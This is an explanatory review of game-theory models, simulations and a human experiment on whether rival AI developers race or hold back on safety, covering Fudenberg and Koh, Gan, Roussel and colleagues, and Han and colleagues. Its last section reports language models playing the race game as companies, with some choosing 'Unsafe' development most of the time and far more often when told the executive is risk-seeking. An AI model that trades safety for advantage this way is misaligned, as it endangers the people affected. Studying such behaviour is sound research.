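Companies have their own argument for racing, which is that if someone is going to build AGI, it should be someone careful, and a careful company has no influence if it falls behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes forms of this argument to three company heads. Dario Amodei wants Anthropic at the frontier so that it can influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to counter competitors whose AI he considered misaligned. Sam Altman of OpenAI presents AGI under democratic leadership as protection against authoritarian versions.

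The paper calculates how much this belief adds to the value of winning. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. If the company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, in whatever units it uses, winning reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, the reduction is 100, so the more such a company fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry.

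This reasoning is sound if the company is right about its rival and if rushing does not make either company's AGI less safe. But every company can believe that it is the most careful, and at most one can be right. If a company is wrong about this, racing brings the danger forward, even though the company believes racing reduces it.

### Speed as a cure for uncertainty

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps favours a faster and more open race, mainly to shorten the time each side spends guessing what the other has, rather than to help one side win. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and argues that the longer it takes, the longer each side will assume the worst and build more. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly knew little about each other's intentions between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

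Once developed, AGI might help leaders avoid misunderstandings, for instance by simulating how an adversary would interpret a blockade. Kreps assumes that rivals could observe some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and how much computing power is in use.

Racing makes that openness harder. A competitor that wants to win has good reason to hide its methods so that nobody copies them, and Kreps concedes that a country that discloses its progress may suffer if its rival does not. Her argument also weakens if AGI is close. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and competitors would gain little by hurrying.

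### How beliefs about risk change the game

People who agree on the value of winning and losing can still disagree about whether to race because they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning with a safe AGI is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AGI is worth 0.2, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets 0.7. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

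Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if one side races and 30 per cent if both do. One side's expected payoffs are then:

- If it races alone: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80
- If both hold back: 0.70
- If both race: 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.42
- If it holds back while the other races: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Each competitor does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a competitor gets 0.80 by racing and 0.70 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 0.42 by racing and 0.16 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 0.42, although both would have had 0.70 if neither had raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

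With the same payoffs but higher risks, the game changes:

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Assurance game |
| 40% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Holding back is always better |

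In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if and only if the other does. With risks of 40 and 50 per cent, racing against a rival that holds back yields only 0.60, so neither side wants to break a mutual halt. But if one side expects the other to race, it should race too. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 64 per cent likely to do the same.

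If the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent with one racer and 90 per cent with two, a competitor does better to hold back and let its rival race alone. If the risk with one racer stays at 40 per cent, this is true only when the risk with two is above 80 per cent.

In this example, a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game when the risk of racing alone passes 30 per cent. That figure depends on how much a mutual halt is worth. If a halt were worth only 0.5, perhaps because people would have to wait decades for new medicines, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The payoff for losing affects how much trust a halt requires, but not the threshold. If losing were worth 0 instead of 0.2, each side would have to be more than 71 per cent sure that the other would halt.

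### Which game are the competitors playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two identical players who choose whether to cooperate on safe development before a race has begun. According to the summary in *Strategic Preemption*, cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. The players face the prisoner's dilemma of the title only when the advantage outweighs the harm. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly finds that rivals may have reason to cooperate once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

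The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that for many plausible beliefs the danger is already great enough. It answers a supporter of racing who wrote: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In the essay's model, the risk of a catastrophe is the same whether one side builds superintelligence or both do. The race becomes an assurance game when that risk is greater than

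w/(w + d)

where w is how much better winning is than a world in which nobody builds it, and d is how much worse a catastrophe is. In the example above, winning is 0.3 better than a mutual halt and a catastrophe is 0.7 worse, which gives the same threshold of 30 per cent. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of 10 per cent is enough. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

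The difficulty is in choosing values for d and w. A ratio of nine to one seems low for someone who counts human extinction as the loss of everything. A leader who expects AGI to cure ageing within his own lifetime may put the value of winning much closer to the size of the loss, and the threshold then approaches 50 per cent. The essay also claims only that neither side would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep, so each would still need some way to check that the other was keeping it.

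Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by adjusting a table of payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, a mutual halt 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the mutual race to 1 because of the dangers of racing, and racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about a decisive advantage. A country now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing against one that races. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order is a judgement. They count the added danger only when both sides race, although one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe alone. Counting that danger too would have lowered the payoff for racing alone below 3 and strengthened their case.

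Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses to make the technology as safe as possible. A pause in this model only delays the contest, because one state still wins in the end. If a state that races wins, the chance of a catastrophe is 15 per cent. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

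The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Take two equally capable states that know fairly well what it takes to succeed and that get nothing if they lose. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
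- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. A smaller penalty for losing also lowers them.

When one state is well ahead, it may pause for fear of a catastrophe while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

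Extinction would presumably harm a state more than nine times as much as a safe win would benefit it, so a moratorium seems to be the better choice under the model. But states act on what they believe, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and little of it concerns what heads of government privately believe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

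### How a shared catastrophe can drop out of the calculation

In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of the 2026 essay, a bad enough catastrophe gives both sides a reason to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player deploys first. The paper derives its "suicide region", in which players race despite an expected loss, from a single subtraction.

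Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the first player to deploy it safely and nothing to the second. Deploying it costs 10. There is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each player 200. The expected payoffs are:

- For the first player: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30
- For the second player: −0.4 × 200 = −80

Both players lose on average, but the second loses 50 more. Both payoffs include the expected loss of 80 from a catastrophe, so the difference between them is the expected prize of 60 minus the cost of 10. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200, the payoffs would be −350 and −400, and the first player would still be 50 better off.

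Deploying first is generally better than deploying second if the prize is worth more than about 17, but deploying has a positive expected return only if the prize is worth more than 150. The suicide region lies between these values. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 683. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which racing is irrational for the two players together, without deterring either of them.

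The paper explains that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that does not strike first keeps the peace as long as its enemy also refrains, so it loses nothing by waiting. The expected loss from a nuclear war is then only a reason not to strike, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger that reason is. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a competitor in this way, because its rival's AGI can cause the same catastrophe.

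This reasoning assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If there were a real chance that neither would deploy, each player would compare −30 with the value of the status quo. A value of 0 would be better for both. *Strategic Preemption* describes players who are already in a race and expect each other to continue, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race starts. The two results are compatible, because in an assurance game it is also rational to race against a rival that will certainly race.

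The loss also cancels out only if both players' systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a rival that no longer feared being overtaken spent another year on safety and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent. A player would then lose 20 by coming second, less than the 30 it would lose by going first. The larger the catastrophe, the stronger its reason to wait would be.

If the assumptions do hold, a serious accident that killed many people but left the prize intact would not slow the race. The players would learn that a catastrophe was worse than they had thought, but the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when they decide whether to race. The accident could even speed up players who each believed that they were the safer one. The paper's one exception is an accident bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by making developers pay for unsafe deployment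 or share the prize.

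## Can rivals slow down together without being forced to?

In most of the models above, each competitor chooses once and cannot react to the others. Real developers watch one another for years, and if one slows down, its rivals may slow down too. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have built two models of when rivals would do this without a law or treaty forcing them to. In these models, it depends mainly on how dangerous progress is compared with how profitable it is, and on how quickly each firm can tell what the other is doing.

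### How far rivals go when each can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until one stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. To decide whether to stop, each firm compares the hazard rate with the percentage by which another year of progress would raise its profits from then on if its rival stood still.

Suppose a firm's future profits are worth $100 billion and another year of progress would add 3 per cent. If the hazard rate, the chance of losing all those profits, is 2 per cent a year, continuing would gain the firm $3 billion and cost it $2 billion in expected losses, so it continues. Once the hazard rate rises to 4 per cent, the expected loss is $4 billion, and the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

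A firm that stops alone is still exposed to the same disaster and also loses business to its rival. But if the rival can see the stop, it now faces the same comparison on its own, a profit gain of 3 per cent against a hazard of 4 per cent, and it stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so when stops are visible immediately, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard exceeds the profit gain.

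Both firms would do better if they stopped earlier. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profits by 3 per cent and lowers its rival's by 2 per cent. When both advance, each gains only about 1 per cent, so a joint stop would benefit both once the hazard passed 1 per cent. But either firm could still gain by going on alone, so both continue until the hazard reaches 3 per cent.

Some of the danger would exist even without rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competitors develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. In one of their examples, where better technology lowers production costs, a monopolist stops at 0.51 on the technology scale and the competitors stop by 0.59.

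The stopping rule also allows very large risks when profits grow quickly. If another year of progress would double a firm's profits, the firm breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of disaster that year, since it ends up with either twice as much or nothing. The rule tolerates such risks because firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A chief executive who also counted the loss of his own life, or of everybody else's, would stop much sooner.

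In the basic model, there is no further risk once both firms stop. But if existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only keeps the risk from growing. A firm then compares its profit gain with the yearly increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the hazard rate and the discount rate (the rate at which the firm marks down future profits).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent and another year of progress would add half a percentage point to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is already 5 per cent, the loss from continuing is 0.5/(5 + 5), or 5 per cent, so a firm that would gain 3 per cent stops. If the hazard rate is already 45 per cent, the loss is only 0.5/(5 + 45), or 1 per cent, so the same firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

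### Slow news and stubborn rivals

A firm may not find out immediately that its rival has stopped. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the news takes too long on average, stopping first never pays, and a race that ends only in disaster becomes an equilibrium. When the hazard and growth rates are constant, the longest average delay that avoids this is

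(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard rate, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their results with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, the longest acceptable delay is 15 years. It is so long because a hazard rate of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year, which gives a firm a great deal to gain from ending the race.

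With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, because the one that goes on longer ends up slightly ahead. Both therefore stop later than they would if news were immediate. This delay gets shorter as news gets faster.

Doubt about the rival does more damage than slow news. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a company whose head sincerely saw no danger would behave in the same way. The outcome then depends on trust, meaning the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With the figures above and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

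- Below about 9 per cent trust, neither firm ever stops, even if both are in fact rational.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, two outcomes are stable. Rational firms may all stop at the same moment, or they may race until disaster. No firm would stop first and hope that the other followed.
- Above about 17 per cent, stopping first is worth the gamble. Two rational firms could still both wait too long, but at 50 per cent trust the chance that they race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

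These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is high. If the hazard rate were 0.6, a little above the profit gain of 0.5, a firm would need about 38 per cent trust to stop first.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make a joint stop harder before it makes it easier. Take two firms with about 8 per cent trust. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, they can still stop together on a known date, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival soon follows.

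In the model, news that a company has stopped is always true. A real company could halt its largest training run but keep looking for better methods with smaller ones. Its rivals would have trouble telling a complete stop from a partial one, which would have much the same effect as news that travels slowly.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study restraint less drastic than a permanent stop. In their model, two firms can slow down, pause and start again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive and may rise with the distance. "Racing" means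 moving at speed 1, and "pacing" means moving along with the threshold at speed g.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Racing is faster than pacing by 0.5. If both firms race, the profits of each grow faster than under pacing by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a leader slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival races, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth. These two numbers are the boundaries between three regions:

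| Hazard rate during a race | Chance of disaster per unit of time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | Only racing is stable |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 1 | Above 63% | Pacing is stable and racing is not |

If the hazard rises during the race, the figure to use is the constant rate that would reduce the firms' expected profits by the same amount. The boundaries in this example are high because profits grow quickly. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, they would be 0.05 and 0.1.

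In the lowest region, both firms are better off racing than pacing, even after accounting for the danger to themselves. An enforceable agreement to pace would gain them nothing, so only someone who counted the harm to others would want to slow them down. In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, as in the assurance game, except that the choices now play out over time. The advantage of racing can be small. With a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.345 if it races too and 0.340 if it slows down for a while.

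Two kinds of behaviour can sustain pacing in the middle region without a court or a regulator. In one, a leader holds to the threshold until its rival catches up, and the two then advance side by side. In the other, both firms pace until either one races, after which both race forever. The threat to race is believable because racing is a firm's best response once its rival races.

However, the firms can wait too long to slow down. If they are already far above the threshold, they would have to pause for a long time before safety research caught up, and would be in danger throughout. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, both do better by continuing to race, even if they would have chosen to pace earlier.

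Safety research that raises the threshold faster makes pacing easier to sustain. With g = 0.8, the boundaries in the example fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the research only makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, the hazard rate falls and the firms may return to racing, which is similar to the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

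In the case described so far, each firm can see how capable its rival is. In practice, developers often use a model internally before they release it, and outsiders may not know what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it and the rival sees it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts to race too, the firm that cheated has a lead that the rival cannot close.

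The lag makes a difference only in the middle region. At lower levels of danger, firms do not pace even if they can see everything. At higher levels, pacing is stable however long the lag. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, their formulas give the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag, if the unit of time is a year |
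|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.75 | About 3 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |

A discount rate of 3 means that the firms care very little about profits more than a year away. More patient firms would tolerate longer lags. But however patient the firms are, the closer they are to preferring a race, the less secrecy it takes to start one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. They give METR, which tests frontier models, as an example. This would make pacing possible at more levels of danger but would not guarantee it, because mutual racing is also always an equilibrium in the model with a lag.

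### What a common rule would change

Gan uses the model of three laboratories mentioned earlier to estimate how much a common rule could reduce the danger. Each laboratory divides its computing power in fixed shares among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed for longer to the systems it already has.

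The results for several arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
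| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is close to a halt. The laboratories still make progress with 0.06 per cent of their computing power because Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months. All these figures assume that each laboratory spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. If each spent 25 per cent, the risk under the common rule would be about 4 per cent. Without the rule, the same increase would only lower the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would offset part of the added safety by racing faster.

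By Gan's figures, the laboratories go so fast mainly because a delay would lose them ground in the race. Gan measures the benefit of a delay by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Laboratories under a common rule would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for later profits, 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and about 7.5 make up for the lost ground.

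How much of the risk is attributed to the contest and how much to the externality depends on which is removed first. If arriving early no longer brought any reward, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but counted all the danger that their own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Gan's figure of 65 per cent for the contest is the average of 91 and 39. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to what it gains from speed.

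In Gan's model, when only one laboratory holds back, it achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule does. Its rivals slow down somewhat, but most of the danger remains. A joint promise to go slowly would not hold either, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it. These results seem to contradict *Racing to Ruin*, in which one firm stops when it sees the other stop. They differ mainly because Gan's laboratories set their research shares only once, so they cannot wait to see whether the others slow down, or speed up later to punish one that cheats. The model therefore probably understates what voluntary restraint could achieve among companies that watch one another closely.

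The only voluntary arrangement that works in Gan's model is for every laboratory to publish its findings immediately. This removes both the contest and the externality, because each laboratory's research then brings forward profits and danger for everybody. Each laboratory therefore weighs the two as the whole industry would.

Gan's study is a working paper, and its inputs are mostly assumptions. The speed and danger of the race, the number of companies, and the estimate that government safety reviews would reduce the risk to 40 per cent all come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan uses that estimate to work out how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value and that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research.

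Changing these inputs affects the size of the benefit more than its direction. For example, if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model no longer fits the assumed race, because the laboratories would exceed that speed even without competing. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates in that range, at 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not estimates for a race at full speed.

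### How long could two countries hold back?

Countries can respond to each other's cheating if they discover it in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause capability research. Each can pay to monitor the other, but will do so only if the agreement is worth more to it than the monitoring costs.

If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to close its six-month lag, because at first it gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to copy as the gap closes. During a joint pause, both countries' computing power would keep growing, so a follower that secretly restarted after two years could catch up in less than six months. As the pause went on, the leader would have less time to notice and respond to a restart, so it would have to monitor more closely.

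In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would make an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, cooperation could last 25.5 months. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and on the same scenario as the model of three laboratories. The general conclusion that the agreement eventually breaks down depends only on computing power continuing to grow during the pause, so an agreement that also limited the number of chips would last longer.

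### Does transparency help or harm?

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams that know more about their capabilities take more risks, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, more information usually makes restraint easier. It is not unusual for information to do harm in such situations. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that information can have a negative value when people act strategically.

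The two results are compatible because capability means something different in each model. In the 2013 model, it is an advantage each team has before making its only choice. Nobody can respond to that choice, so no team can hold back in the hope that others will do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability results from all its past decisions about speed. A rival that sees it can tell whether the firm has kept to the slower pace, and still has time to respond.

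News about a competitor can therefore be harmful or useful depending on when it arrives. If a developer is deciding whether to skip its final tests and learns that a competitor will release a similar model next week, it may well skip them, and the competitor cannot respond before the release. But if the developer is deciding whether to begin a year-long project to train a much more powerful model, news that its competitor has postponed a similar project makes it safer to wait, and each can keep checking on the other.

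Transparency also carries a risk that these models leave out. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to copy or sabotage what is there. Companies have a similar reason to keep competitors out of their laboratories. An evaluator that reported how capable a company's unreleased models were, but not how they worked, would avoid much of this risk. It would still give rivals most of the information that pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

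## What do experiments and simulated races show?

The equilibrium models assume that competitors work out their best response to one another. Real companies may instead copy what worked for others, stick to habits or misjudge their rivals. Simulations and experiments can show whether players still cut safety when they behave in these ways.

### Why the length of the race matters

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads because players imitate those who earn more. In its simulation, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race for a prize.

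In each round, a developer chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development has a cost, while Unsafe development has none and is faster by a factor of s. If s is 1.5, a developer that always chooses Unsafe finishes a 90-round race in 60 rounds. The two developers also share a small income from their current products in every round, and the faster one gets more of it.

If a developer is Unsafe in a round, others may find out, and it then earns nothing for that round. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out all its winnings. The chance of a setback is p if the developer is always Unsafe and p/2 if it is Unsafe half the time.

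In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned during it. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a shared income of 4 per round, so in a race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round. With s = 1.5, two Unsafe developers win prizes 1.5 times as fast as two Safe ones, but lose a share p of them. They still do better if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or p is below about 33 per cent.

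Unsafe development spreads even when the risk is much higher than that, because it also takes the prize away from Safe rivals. Suppose that half of all developers are Safe. A Safe developer gets half the prize against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe one and half against another Unsafe one. On average, an Unsafe developer therefore gets three times as much as a Safe one, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safe development spreads only if 4.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so the risk p must be above 78 per cent.

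If the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, all developers end up choosing Unsafe, although each would earn more if all chose Safe. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation in a short race only in this range. The range widens when more than two developers race, because an Unsafe developer is then more likely to win. The chance of being found out deters few developers, since the income at stake is only 4 and the prize is 10,000.

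In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers depend mainly on their regular income, and being caught developing unsafely matters a great deal. Suppose Safe development costs 1 per round, others notice Unsafe development half the time, and p is 20 per cent. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round. If one switched to Unsafe, it would earn only 0.96 on average, so both stay Safe, even though each would earn 1.2 if both were Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage developers to take more risks.

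That advice depends on the model's definition of welfare as the developers' average earnings. This definition suits a technology whose failures hurt mainly its makers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share the damage from a setback. The results for short races did not change, but this version still leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. The race to AGI resembles the short race if developers think that AGI is near and worth far more than their present sales.

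In this model, each developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gave developers fixed sets of rivals instead. The results barely changed when every developer had the same number of rivals, but Unsafe development became much rarer, in both short and long races, when a few developers had very many rivals and most had few. This probably offers little reassurance about AGI, because the handful of frontier developers all compete with one another.

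### How people behaved in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and used data from 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. When it ended, the player further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split them if they were level.

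Only a winner could suffer a setback, and a winner who did lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round.

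Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

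The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing how the others had played. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. However, 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so risk was not the only difference between the groups. The difference in how often they chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

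People therefore responded to risk far less than theory predicts. In an evolutionary model of this game, nearly everyone chooses Unsafe at the two lower risk levels and Safe at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the model to their data only by assuming that players imitate success very weakly and often pick a strategy at random.

### Did players copy their rivals?

After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. They estimated the size of this effect for a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival. If that player would choose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time after the rival chose Safe, the player would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe.

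The same tendency appeared in the preregistered type of analysis, but it was weaker. The increase was from 50 to about 57 per cent and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This analysis allows for some pairs being more inclined than others to choose Unsafe throughout the race. Part of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

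There is less evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

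Exploratory findings like these justify a new experiment but only weakly support a conclusion, because researchers who search a dataset for patterns will find some by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their estimates do not show that one player's move caused the other's. If players do copy each other, a rival's restraint could encourage restraint, as the models of pacing require, but a rival's haste could also encourage haste.

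The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group of people who developed the technology without a rival.

Finally, players in this game could harm only themselves by taking risks. A player who fell behind was safe, so when the risk was high, a player could be better off letting the other win. Holding back would offer no such protection against an AGI catastrophe, which could make people race harder than they did in the experiment. But people might also be more careful if their choices endangered others, and the experiment does not show which effect is stronger.

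### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players. They also calculated which feature of the game best predicted each player's next move:

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next move |
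|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

Players that choose Unsafe about equally often can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high.

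Most models also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two across all its races.

When Pham and colleagues' instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to their choices. The two are not equivalent, however, because a person's attitude is their own disposition, while the model receives an instruction before every move.

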